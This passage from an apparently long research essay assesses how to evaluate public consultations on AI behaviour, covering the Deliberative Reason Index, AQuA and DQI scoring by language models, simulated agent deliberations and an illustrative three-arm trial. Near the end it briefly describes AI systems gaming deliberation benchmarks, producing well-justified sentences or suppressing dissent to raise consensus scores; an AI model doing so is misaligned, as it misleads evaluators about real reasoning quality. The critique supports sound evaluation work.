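| Uster | 15 | 0.39 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.50 |
| Winterthur | 16 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.52 |
| Zukunftsrat | 63 | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.50 |
| Health costs | 56 | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.20 |

The adjustment hardly changes the results, so random answers probably don't explain the rises in the first four forums. The score for the forum on health costs barely rose, with or without the adjustment. This forum appears to be the citizens' assembly for which Flechtner used a language model to draft the survey statements. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the assembly didn't improve its members' reasoning or the statements didn't cover what changed their minds.

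### Who writes the statements

The index's sensitivity to the choice of statements is a bigger problem if the same people write the briefing and the survey. Participants may learn the organisers' way of dividing the issue and then answer a survey that divides it the same way. Their answers would fit together better, partly because they had learned which consideration was supposed to go with which option.

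To draft statements automatically, Flechtner collected 444,869 Swiss news articles and split them into paragraphs. A program found the paragraphs closest to each of eight themes, and he divided them by the political leaning of the newspaper. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then drafted five statements for each combination of theme and leaning, 200 in all. Experts chose 28 of them for the survey.

Flechtner tested the method by generating statements about food policy and comparing them with a survey that a researcher had written for an earlier Swiss assembly. He found acceptable matches for 20 of the 41 human-written statements and seven of the eight policy options. He used a smaller and weaker model for this test, so a better one might find more matches. There is also no single correct list of statements, and some of the unmatched generated statements may have been useful.

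The method missed pessimistic statements, such as claims that a sustainable food system was incompatible with affordable food, and unusual views, such as that global warming would benefit food production. These omissions matter more than the total, since people who hold such views could look inconsistent only because the organisers didn't anticipate their reasons.

This would be a particular problem if an AI company used its own model to write a survey about how that model should behave. Flechtner's models tended to produce neutral or positive statements. A survey about chatbots also needs statements from people who think the company is lying, warnings are useless, or nobody should use the product. Experts can add these statements, but only if they notice the omission.

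### Later studies of human groups

Veri (2024), in *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged*, used the index to study three panels on climate change in the Swiss towns of Uster, Winterthur and Thalwil. Each panel had 20 or 21 residents, who met for four days and were paid 600 francs. The organisers' lottery took account of how politically active people were, so that the panels would include some who rarely took part in politics. Veri found that deliberation raised these participants' scores until they were comparable with those of the more politically active ones.

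The result is encouraging, but an individual's score is a poor measure of personal ability because it also depends on everyone else's answers. If the active members came to understand an issue the way a less active member already did, her score would rise even if she gave the same answers before and after deliberation.

Veri and Niemeyer then added three Swiss mini-publics to the original 19 forums. The index rose in 19 of the 22 cases, significantly in 14, and fell in the other three, significantly in one. The average effect was large, at 0.89 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. Standardising the effects puts them in the same units but doesn't make the surveys equivalent.

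The researchers looked for combinations of conditions that went with large or small improvements. Long forums of ordinary citizens did well when they had plenty of group building, no vote and little direct influence on policy. Forums of ordinary citizens also did well when the issue was simple and they had a lot of influence. Stakeholders did poorly when they had a lot of influence, as did short forums that voted and did little group building. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned participants into partisans.

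Organisers could treat these combinations as suggestions to test. Veri and Niemeyer considered six conditions, each roughly present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, but they had 22 forums. The finding about stakeholders is based on two of those forums.

### The same small circle

The 2025 article by Veri and Niemeyer reuses the original 19 cases, and both of them helped to develop the index, so it is not an independent replication. They say their 22 cases were all the mini-publics where anyone had measured the index by then. No team without ties to the developers appears to have repeated the main result with human groups since. Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* applies the index to groups of language models, but it relies on the 19-forum study as evidence that the index is valid, and Veri examined Flechtner's thesis.

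The index's developers were the first to test it, as is normal for a new measure, and they have been open about some of its weaknesses. The most specific published criticism of the formula comes from Veri. But the developers also share ideas about what deliberation is, and they made many of the decisions about which forums to include and how to rate them. Niemeyer and colleagues have published their data, surveys and code, so another team could repeat the analysis fairly easily. That team could start by checking how much the average rise depends on the choice of statements, for instance by recalculating each score after dropping a few statements at random.

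All of the original 19 forums were in Western countries, and the three additions were Swiss. AI companies have also consulted people in Brazil and India. One advantage of the index for comparing countries is that it isn't affected by whether people tend to use the top or the bottom of a rating scale. But a list of statements from American newspapers could leave out the considerations that matter most to somebody in India.

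### Nobody seems to have tried it on AI behaviour

No published consultation on how an AI model should behave appears to have used the index. Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises involved no discussion, so there was no before and after to measure. Meta's forums surveyed people twice, but their organisers reported ratings of separate proposals and did not design the questions to link people's rankings of options with the considerations behind them.

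Meta's 2023 event had a far larger control group than the 19-forum study, and its participants talked in many small groups. A similar forum could fill some of the gaps in the evidence if its organisers added a DRI survey on a single rule. They could then calculate the change in DRI for each small group and see whether groups that heard the same briefing improved by different amounts. Differences larger than chance would produce would suggest that what people said to one another had affected the scores.

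## Can language models score a discussion?

A forum as large as Meta's produces far more talk than trained coders can read. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) count 54,990 contributions from 1,368 English-language small-group discussions on Stanford's video platform between July 2022 and March 2024. At 20 seconds per criterion, one person would need more than 1,200 hours to score every contribution on four criteria. Gelauff and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 could score a 45-minute discussion for under $4, about a quarter of what one human rater would cost at California's minimum wage.

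To automate the scoring, researchers start with contributions that people have already coded. They can train a model on most of these until its scores resemble the coders', or give a general-purpose model the scoring rules in a prompt, sometimes with a few coded examples. Either way, they should test the model on held-out text (coded contributions it has not seen), because a model can reproduce the scores it was trained on without being able to score new contributions accurately.

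### AQuA: twenty features in one score

In *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained a system that scores each comment from 0 to 5 based on 20 features, such as whether it justifies a claim or mocks somebody. They used 13,069 comments from the Facebook pages of four German news outlets, which trained coders had scored on each feature from 0 (clearly absent) to 3 (clearly present). For each feature, they added a small set of trainable layers, called an adapter, to an existing language model. They trained the adapters on 65% of the comments, used 15% to choose the best version of each, and tested on the remaining 20%.

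For some of the comments, crowd workers had judged whether the comment enriched the discussion. The researchers weighted each feature by its correlation with these judgments.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 |
| Refers to another user's personal characteristics | 0.211 |
| Is relevant to the topic | 0.209 |
| Tells a personal story | 0.106 |
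| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.152 |

To score a comment, the system multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the total:

AQuA = 5 × (weighted sum + 1.669) / 6.659

Behrendt and colleagues tried this on speeches from Europolis, the European Deliberative Poll. In one speech, a participant asked another how far the problem of labour migration was growing. The adapters gave the speech a 3 for asking a question, a 3 for addressing another participant and a 3 for referring to earlier content. All three features have small negative weights, so the weighted sum was −0.418 and the score was 0.94, the lowest of any speech. But Gerber's revised DQI counted questions as a sign of good deliberation. People on a panel about chatbots should ask about what they don't understand, and an organiser who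 ranked groups by AQuA could penalise them for it.

Some of the weights are based on very little data. Only one of the 178 comments used for the personal characteristics weight had that feature. Discrimination has a small positive weight, based on eight comments. One of the three highest-scoring Europolis speeches argued that Germany needed immigrants because its population was ageing. An adapter labelled it clearly discriminatory, which raised its score from 3.90 to 3.97.

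The adapters had an average F1 of 0.78 on the test comments. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The adapters scored 0.69 for justification, 0.48 for sarcasm and 0.37 for relevance. Their highest score, 0.97, was for polite greetings and farewells, which were absent from 99% of the comments used to set the weights. If the test data had a similar balance, a model that always answered "absent" would do about as well.

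### Rating contributions on Stanford's platform

Gelauff and colleagues prompted GPT-4 instead of training a model. They gave it the topic, everything said so far on the agenda item and a new contribution, then asked it to rate the new contribution from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Using the same criteria, eight research assistants rated 30 contributions from Shaping Our Future, the 2021 event at American colleges.

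| Criterion | Agreement among people | Model's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives examples or anecdotes | 0.52 | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| Introduces new ideas | 0.45 | 2.93 | 3.35 |
| Builds on earlier statements | 0.61 | 4.03 | 3.79 |
| Is likely to improve the discussion that follows | 0.50 | 4.10 | 3.79 |

The agreement figure is 1 when everyone gives the same rating and 0 when ratings are as scattered as random ones. At 0.52, people's ratings of the same contribution have a standard deviation of about one point, which is large on a five-point scale.

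The researchers then checked whether the model or human raters came closer to the average rating of the other people. The model beat single raters on all four criteria and pairs of raters on every criterion except examples. Groups of three beat the model on all four. The results are a good reason to use the model instead of a single research assistant, but single ratings were so noisy that they were easy to beat. The test was also small, with only thirty contributions.

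The model rates some criteria too low and others too high, but this matters less when researchers compare two versions of a process. Stanford's platform sends a message inviting people to speak after they have been quiet for three minutes, but skips some of these messages at random. People requested a turn within 30 seconds about 10% of the time when they got the message and 6% when they didn't. The model rated what they then said no lower than contributions that followed a skipped message. If it underrates examples equally in both cases, the comparison still holds. Announcing that a consultation had scored 2.5 out of 5 for justification would be less safe.

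The word "justification" can also mislead, because Gelauff and colleagues use it for examples and anecdotes, whereas the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) gives an illustration only 1 out of 3. The invented panellist who described the false message her mother received could score high on their measure and low on the DQI.

### Where models struggle with the DQI

Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, gave several models the DQI's rules, the preceding speeches and up to 100 coded examples. He tested them on held-out speeches from a set of about 1,000 given in the US Congress. With 25 examples, the best model was wrong by an average of 0.43 points per category. That average understates the errors in the other categories because it includes participation, which rarely varies in a parliament and which the models scored almost perfectly. On respect for counterarguments, the same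 model was wrong by about 0.9 points. Extra examples sometimes increased the errors on the level and content of justification.

Bosley treats an average error of one point as roughly comparable to a good human coder's performance. This is too generous, because on a scale from 0 to 2, a model that always answered 1 would never be wrong by more than a point.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) tested four newer models on 200 House of Commons speeches about public safety. Liu combined the models' scores and compared them with those of two human coders, one of whom was Liu.

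| Category | Two people: AC1 | Two people: κ | Models and lead coder: AC1 | Models and lead coder: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Like κ, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it stays high when most speeches get the same score, as about 90% did on respect for groups. For this reason, Liu switched from κ, the planned main measure, to AC1. The switch is defensible, but the κ figures show how little the coders agreed on the speeches that stood out. Liu concludes that the models could replace a human coder on justification and respect for groups. But the two human coders barely agreed beyond chance by κ, so matching them is weak support for that conclusion.

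The lead coder gave 47.5% of speeches the top score for counterarguments, while the other coder gave it to 1%. Liu blames the wording of the scoring rules, which didn't make clear whether a speaker had to name an objection to get credit for answering it. A better model could not fix that ambiguity. Liu did not test appeals to the common good or willingness to compromise.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score debates among AI agents about Korean policy. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed fairly well on respect (κ = 0.66), less well on the common good (0.43) and poorly on justification (0.27). Two of the researchers coded a sample of the same debates and agreed with each other even less on the common good (0.24) and justification (0.19). Models and people therefore have the most trouble scoring the parts of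 the DQI closest to reasoning.

Scores also depend on which model does the judging. GPT-6-sol, which had produced the debates, rated their justification 2.75 out of 3 on average, while the other two models rated it 1.95.

### A perfect copy of an imperfect scheme

Even perfect agreement with human coders would not show that a score measures good deliberation. Suppose DQI scores correlate at 0.5 with how well people reason. A model that reproduced those scores exactly would also correlate at 0.5 with reasoning. If its scores instead correlated at 0.9 with the coders' scores, and its errors were unrelated to reasoning, its correlation with reasoning would be 0.45. A model may apply the rules more consistently than a tired coder, which removes some random error, but it can't account for anything the rules leave out. A perfect copy of the DQI would still give top marks for justification to the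 invented speaker who offered no evidence.

Jang and colleagues show that a scoring scheme can miss whether participants considered each other's arguments. They repeated their debates as monologues in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns, so no agent could consider another's argument. The monologues still scored at least as high as the debates on justification (2.15 against 1.95), the common good (1.43 against 1.34) and respect (1.28 against 1.25). The researchers also scored whether each turn in the debates responded to an earlier speaker, and any automated scheme needs a measure like this.

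### Groups of language models that talk like people

*The Deliberative Deficit* compares AQuA scores with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. He used 11 combinations of models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran 1,980 trials. In a third of the trials, the agents completed a survey twice without any discussion. In the rest, they held two rounds of discussion between the two surveys, with either a brief instruction to deliberate or a longer one about giving reasons and considering other views.

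| | Groups of AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The figure for DRI gain comes from the agents with the longer instruction. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers. The agents began with about a third of the human level of diversity, and groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about half. According to Flechtner, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a view they shared.

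The AQuA comparison is rough because the human scores come from Europolis, where people discussed immigration and climate change, not from the 12 assemblies. Flechtner also reports that the agents' scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 against 0.43, but he appears to compare averages for whole AI discussions with scores for single human speeches. Averages of ten independent human speeches would have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the agents' discussions may not have been unusually uniform.

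The DRI gains are also uncertain because there were only 12 topics. When Flechtner allowed for the choice of topics, the 95% intervals overlapped, at −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The agents gained most, about 0.24, on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on health care in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, and Flechtner suggests that models do worst on ethically contested questions. But the Swiss topic appears to come from the assembly on health costs, where the human members' score barely rose.

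Flechtner's prompt showed each agent its earlier answers before the second survey, which may also have kept the agents' gains small. Jang and colleagues found that agents changed their positions far less when a single line in the prompt reminded them of their starting position. The agents' similarity could also have given them a high DRI from the start, leaving little room to improve.

Even with these doubts, the experiment shows that a group can produce fluent, courteous, well-justified talk when its members disagree little at the start and barely change how their views fit together. An AQuA score near the human average is therefore not enough to show that a group has deliberated. People with the same score may still have reasoned well, because they usually arrive with real differences and normally have to think of a good reason before they can give it. A language model can produce a well-formed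 reason without that effort, so the same sentence from a model is weaker evidence of thought.

### Giving the agents different views

In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to make the agents disagree. He took real participants' survey answers on three topics, sorted them into five clusters per topic, and had a model describe the viewpoint in each cluster. Each agent in a group then adopted one of the five viewpoints.

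Diversity rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve (it changed by −0.058, which was not statistically significant). The agents came to agree more about the considerations (by 0.066) but not about the options (−0.008). Among people who had discussed the same topics, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on options. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their considerations to suit their preferences, whereas people did the reverse.

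The pilot is too small and artificial to establish that. Agents were prompted to adopt their viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", which is close to telling them not to change their minds. Some clusters also contained only one or two people, and on one topic a view held by one of 29 participants got one of the five seats. This made the groups more divided than the real assembly.

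### Can a model stand in for a participant?

Low diversity would matter less if each model could answer like a thoughtful participant. *The Deliberative Deficit* also reports a comparison by Kreia Umbelino and Veri of 54 language models with 526 people in 24 deliberations. The researchers gave the models the same DRI surveys the people had completed after deliberating, and measured how well each model's answers fitted with the people's. Models averaged 0.18 and people averaged 0.34, with people scoring higher in 19 of the 24 cases. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher than other models.

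The average covers a lot of variation. People clearly outperformed 23 of the models and did about as well as the other 31. The comparison also favoured the people, who had just spent time on the issue together, while the models had been given neither the briefing nor the discussion.

Jang and colleagues gave models more information about the people they represented. They built 498 agents from the survey records of South Koreans who took part in a 2017 Deliberative Poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, along with a summary of both sides' arguments. Among the real participants who took a side, 59.3% supported resuming construction before the main three-day session and 59.2% did afterwards. With each of the six models tested, most agents ended up in favour of stopping construction. A company that simulated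 a consultation in this way could get a convincing transcript that reached the wrong conclusion.

### When participants get help from AI

In consultations with real people, participants who use AI to write could also score higher without having thought any further about the issue. An assistant could turn a brief objection into a clear proposal with a reason. If this raised the AQuA values for solutions and justification from 0 to 3 and changed nothing else, the score would rise by about 1.5 points, more than three times the standard deviation among Europolis speeches.

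Organisers can encourage this without meaning to. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes a version of the participation platform adhocracy+ that highlights comments with high AQuA scores. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) argues that highlighting good posts motivates people to write better ones. Highlighting may do that, but it also gives people a reason to ask a chatbot for the kind of comment the platform highlights.

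AI can also help people prepare without writing anything for them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 391 groups of three Americans to different activities before a text discussion of a policy. Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On an automated version of the DQI, the chatbot groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than the groups whose members wrote alone. A difference of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen control group about 59% of the time. The improvement was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

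This is encouraging, because people wrote the messages themselves when they no longer had the chatbot. But the same model, Gemma 4, acted as both chatbot and judge. Participants may have learned to reason better, or they may have picked up ways of writing that the model rates highly. Li and colleagues checked the judge against another model and against human readings of 108 messages, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Participants also reported more empathy with and better understanding of their opponents, though asking them to state an opponent's argument would be a stronger test.

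The difficulty is greater when an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine writes the group's statement, because the participants did not choose its words and may approve it without working through their differences. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests using the DRI to check whether they did. Participants would have to complete the survey themselves, before and after the discussion, because an AI assistant that can write a well-reasoned comment can also give consistent survey answers.

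## What would a sound evaluation of a public consultation measure?

No single measure can show that people deliberated well, but an evaluator can combine several to cover the gaps in each. This requires planning before the discussion begins, because it is too late to add a control group or baseline survey afterwards.

The following design is an illustration that no company has run. In it, an AI company wants the public's help with one disputed clause of its model specification, on whether the model may write political messages tailored to a single voter.

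### An illustrative design with three randomly assigned groups

The company recruits 1,500 adults who all agree to give up a weekend if asked. After they complete a first survey, a lottery divides them into three arms of 500: survey-only, briefing and discussion. The briefing arm reads a briefing and watches experts answer questions on video. The discussion arm gets the same briefing and videos, then talks for six hours in groups of ten. Everyone in all three arms takes a second survey after the weekend and a third six months later.

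| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Survey-only arm, first survey against second | The news, and the effect of answering the same questions twice |
| Briefing arm against survey-only arm | The effect of the briefing and the experts |
| Discussion arm against briefing arm | The added effect of the discussion |
| Second survey against third, in every arm | Which changes last |

The lottery is held late to avoid the heavy dropout that weakened the comparison with controls in Meta's 2023 forum. The evaluator also compares everyone assigned to each arm, including people who don't turn up. If discussion moves those who attend by one point and 80% attend, the measured difference will be 0.8 points. That understates the effect on people who attended, but the comparison isn't skewed by who chose to come.

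People who talk about a subject for six hours also spend six hours thinking about it. To separate the effect of talking from the effect of thinking, the company could add a fourth arm whose members spend the six hours alone, writing down arguments.

The third survey helps detect conformity. Someone who gave in to her group may return to her old view after leaving the group, although she may also do so because she has forgotten a good argument. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* also recommend agreeing on dates to contact participants again.

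Researchers have run similar experiments on other topics. Carman (2015) describes a trial on the use of medical evidence in US healthcare, which compared four methods of deliberation with a control group that received only reading materials. AIR, the institute that ran the trial, reports in *Public Deliberation* that it involved 1,338 people, with 76 discussion groups.

*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight of the revenues and for limits on government borrowing. An earlier report on the experiment, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017), found that information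 alone had no significant effect. This is evidence against the suspicion that the briefing causes most of the change in opinion. But the information may have had a real effect that was too small to reach significance, and a briefing might have a larger effect on a subject like chatbots, which many people have already used.

### Why 500 participants count as 345

People who talk to one another influence one another, so their answers partly repeat the same information. The intra-group correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this overlap. It is the share of all the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. For *n* people in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is:

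n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 500 people in groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 500 / 1.45, or about 345. An evaluator who treated all 500 as independent would report more certainty than the data support.

Adding groups helps more than enlarging them. If the company doubled the discussion arm to 1,000 people, 100 groups of ten would provide as much information as 690 independent people, while 50 groups of 20 would provide only as much as 513.

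The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.05. Sandefur and colleagues found no evidence of peer effects within their groups, which suggests the correlation can be small. An evaluator should still plan for some correlation, because it is too late to recruit more groups once the results are in.

The sample size also limits which questions the evaluation can answer. Suppose opinions on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.4 points after adjusting for people's first answers. With 500 people in each arm, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.47 points between the discussion and briefing arms. Detecting a 0.3-point difference would take about 1,230 people in each arm. A shift in average opinion is therefore a poor main outcome, and it also may not reflect reasoning.

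The discussion arm provides 50 group scores on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). The briefing arm has no groups, but the evaluator can randomly sort its members into sets of ten and score each set in the same way. If discussion helps people reason together, scores should rise more in the real groups than in these artificial ones.

### Testing what people know

The knowledge test has 12 questions. Four are about facts in the briefing, such as how much difference personal information made to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments.

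Five more questions cover facts that the briefing leaves out. The organisers print each fact on a card and give one card to each person in the briefing and discussion arms, so that two people in a group of ten get each card. One fact might be that some campaigns already buy tailored letters from consultants. At the end of the first day, everybody answers the questions on all five facts. Apart from lucky guesses, people in the briefing arm should know roughly one fact. If people in the discussion arm know three, they have learned roughly two from one another. The organisers then hand out all five cards, so that everybody has the facts before making a final choice.

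This tests whether a group fails to pool what its members know, the problem seen in hidden-profile experiments. The test is imperfect because people may read out a printed card more readily than they mention something from their own lives.

The evaluator chooses a critic of the company, who reads the briefing and then writes the last three questions. These cover things the critic thinks the briefing should have included, such as how often the company catches people who use its model to send misleading messages in bulk. If hardly any participants can answer them, the participants probably made their choice without knowing something important.

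### Forcing a choice between principles

People can support both free political speech and protection from manipulation until they have to choose between them in a specific case. Everybody therefore reads six requests and decides whether the model should comply with each.

In one request, a candidate with little money wants 500 letters, each making only true claims and mentioning something its reader worries about. Agreeing means that some anxious people will feel pressured, but refusing denies the candidate a service that richer rivals can buy. The other requests each change a detail. For instance, one includes a false claim, and in another the sender agrees to publish every letter.

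Participants also rank five possible rules, from refusing all such requests to writing the messages without special limits. The evaluator counts how many of each participant's six decisions match the rule that participant ranked first. A participant who prefers the rule that senders must publish their messages but approves a secret letter may not have noticed what the rule implies, or may have a good reason for an exception. The survey therefore lets her explain the exception or change her ranking.

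A participant who refuses everything can get a perfect score without thinking. So participants also write the best argument against one of their own decisions, and people who disagree with that decision judge whether it states their view fairly.

The evaluator can also vary the candidate's party at random. Suppose people in the survey-only arm approve 60% of requests from their own party and 40% from the other party, while people in the discussion arm approve 52% and 48%. Discussion would have reduced the gap from 20 points to four, and that would be good evidence that people were applying a rule more evenly.

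### The other instruments

For the DRI, participants rate about 30 statements and rank the rules in the first two surveys. The evaluator reports the score and the result of a permutation test.

The organisers record every group. Two coders who haven't seen the survey results score a random 15 of the 50 groups. They score justification and note whether each speaker answers the point someone else just made and whether anyone mentions the facts on the cards. A language model can score the remaining groups if its scores first match the coders' on speeches it hasn't seen.

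The experience survey needs only about eight questions. They should all cover things participants know better than anyone else, such as whether they had a chance to speak, felt pressure to agree or kept an objection to themselves. People who leave early should get the survey too.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

With this many measures, at least one will probably improve by chance, and a company could choose the most flattering result afterwards. The evaluator should therefore publish the main outcome to be measured and what would count as failure before the first survey. The Tanzanian trial's public registration, *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania* (Birdsall, 2015), lists hypotheses about polarisation and the influence of peers and leaders.

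The main outcome here is how well people's decisions on the six requests match their preferred rule. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different thresholds from those in the table.

| Result | Claim the company would have to give up |
|---|---|
| Decisions match rules no better in the discussion arm than in the survey-only arm | The consultation produced more considered judgments |
| The discussion arm knows no more of the card facts than the briefing arm | Participants informed one another |
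| The discussion arm averages below 60% on the briefing questions | Participants knew the basic facts when they decided |
| The DRI rises no more in real groups than in artificial ones | Discussion improved the group's reasoning |
| More than one in five people kept an objection to themselves | Participants could speak freely |
| Participants approve an altered clause almost as often as the real one | The clause says what participants meant |

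Unchanged opinions are not on the list, and neither is continued disagreement, since both can follow from good deliberation.

Some results will be inconclusive. If decisions match rules slightly better in the discussion arm, but the difference is within the margin of error, discussion may have helped a little or not at all. The company shouldn't claim either that discussion worked or that it is useless.

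### Does the clause say what people meant?

An evaluation should test the drafting separately, because whoever turns participants' rankings, reasons and any recommendations into a clause can change their meaning. OpenAI didn't check with its participants whether this had happened. Reber (2025) observes in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that researchers know much better how to evaluate a translation than a synthesis of a political debate.

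An evaluator can begin with reliability. Two teams independently write a clause from the same material, and testers apply both clauses to 40 requests. If the clauses give the same answer for 38 requests, the choice of drafter made little difference, but if they agree on only 28, it changed the outcome for 12 requests.

A company that uses a language model to write the draft should also repeat the process with the contributions in a different order. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites research in which language models' summaries under-represented minority views and varied with the order of the input.

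Participants then see the clause and the model's responses to several requests under it, and say whether the clause matches what they meant. People tend to approve of a document that seems based on their own work, so approval alone is weak evidence of a match. The evaluator therefore warns everyone that some of them will see an altered version, then shows half the participants the real clause and the other half a version with an important change. For example, the real clause might let the model write a tailored message only if the sender agrees to publish it, while the altered one says the model should encourage the sender to publish it. If 85% approve the real clause and 40% approve the altered one, participants are reading carefully and recognise their own rule. If 80% approve the altered one, the 85% approval of the real clause is very little evidence that it matches what they meant.

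The OECD guidelines give participants the final say over the wording of their recommendations and support a minority report for those who disagree. A company that doesn't want to give up control of its specification's text can still publish the participants' wording next to its own.

It should also publish every proposal it rejects, with the reason. "Not feasible" is too vague. Participants and outsiders can dispute a specific reason, such as "The model can't check whether a sender has published a message." For example, they could reply that the sender could supply a link.

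### Who sets the question and who runs the evaluation

A company can run every test in this design honestly and still get the answer it wanted by choosing a convenient question. For example, it could ask how its model should write tailored messages without asking whether the model should write them.

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned a project, what they asked participants to do, and the projects' design and outcomes. An evaluation that starts with the discussion will miss a company's earlier decisions.

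Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed Meta's 2023 forum, says that Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics with Stanford. Meta did not commit beforehand to how it would follow up on the results, and some participants seemed confused about why it was consulting them. In the same report, Malkin says of governments that "a ceiling has been set" on deliberation before anyone selects the participants or experts. Companies can do the same, and the public has fewer ways to hold them to account.

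The way a panel's topic is presented may influence its recommendations. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) report on two panels they observed, a European Commission panel on virtual worlds and a Belgian one on AI. Both introduced citizens to the technology through presentations that resembled a trade show, and both produced recommendations largely in line with existing EU policy. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panels served to build support for that policy, though they accept that agreement with policy is not a problem in itself. Without a comparison group, they can't show that a different framing would have changed the recommendations, but their account gives good reason to test for it.

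In the illustrative design, a committee that includes supporters and opponents of tailored messages would approve the question, the options and the briefing. Participants could add an option before the final ranking. If many ranked a new option first, the company's original list was probably too narrow. Saintraint (2026) argues in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* that evaluations should examine such arrangements, including who selects the experts and how a panel validates its recommendations, as well as the quality of deliberation.

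The evaluator also needs to be independent. The OECD defines independent evaluators as people who have no conflict of interest on the issue, take no part in designing or running the process, and work separately from those who do. Stanford's analysis of Meta's 2023 forum doesn't meet this standard, because Stanford helped design the forum and ran it. The analysis may still be sound, and it includes some unflattering results.

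A company will usually have to pay for the evaluation, so the evaluator's independence has to be protected in other ways. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, the prime minister's department funded the research and the Irish Research Council ran the process for awarding it. An AI company could similarly give the money to a university or research council, which would choose the evaluator. The contract should guarantee the evaluator access to recordings and the right to publish unfavourable results. The *Global Assembly Evaluation Report*, on a worldwide citizens' assembly about climate change, shows what an evaluator can disclose. It names the source of a small grant and describes an ethics review and a data-sharing agreement with the organisers.

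### Guidelines, levels and benchmarks

The OECD's guidelines cover more of the process than this design does, from the purpose and framing of a consultation to its effect on policy. They are weaker on measuring knowledge. They list "perceived knowledge gains" as a criterion and recommend a survey of participants as the minimum method. The other methods include observation, interviews and document reviews, but not a knowledge test or a control group. According to a 2020 OECD report that the guidelines cite, 67% of deliberative processes relied on participants' own reports and only 7% had an independent evaluation.

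The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues also considers how much power the public has. It places both Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums at the level where the public only informs the company. Anthropic did use one of the public's principles to train a model it released, but to reach the next level, it would have had to decide in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's proposals. Publishing reasons for rejections afterwards is not enough, because a company can always find a reason once it knows what it wants to reject.

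Ovadya and colleagues also provide a "Democratic System Card", a list of questions for assessing a process. It includes how far participants could move from shallower to deeper goals and values, and whether the people most affected supplied information. These are good questions, but evaluators must decide for themselves how to answer them. The six requests would help with the first question. For the second, an evaluator could check whether voters who have received tailored messages helped to write the briefing.

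Enríquez and colleagues call for benchmarks that score AI systems on how well they support deliberation. They suggest building on existing measures, including the Discourse Quality Index, the DRI and gains in knowledge. They warn that user satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation, since people may prefer being agreed with to being challenged. They also want independent evaluators to assess deliberation platforms.

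Shared benchmarks would make it easier to compare different companies' consultations. But developers tend to optimise whatever a benchmark rewards, and a system could learn to produce well-justified sentences or tidy survey answers. Using new requests and new card facts for each consultation would make it harder to prepare for the test. Enríquez and colleagues also include "consensus formation" among the things to measure, but it would be better to leave it out of any quality score, because a system could increase it by discouraging people who disagree.

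### The cost, and what a cheaper version must keep

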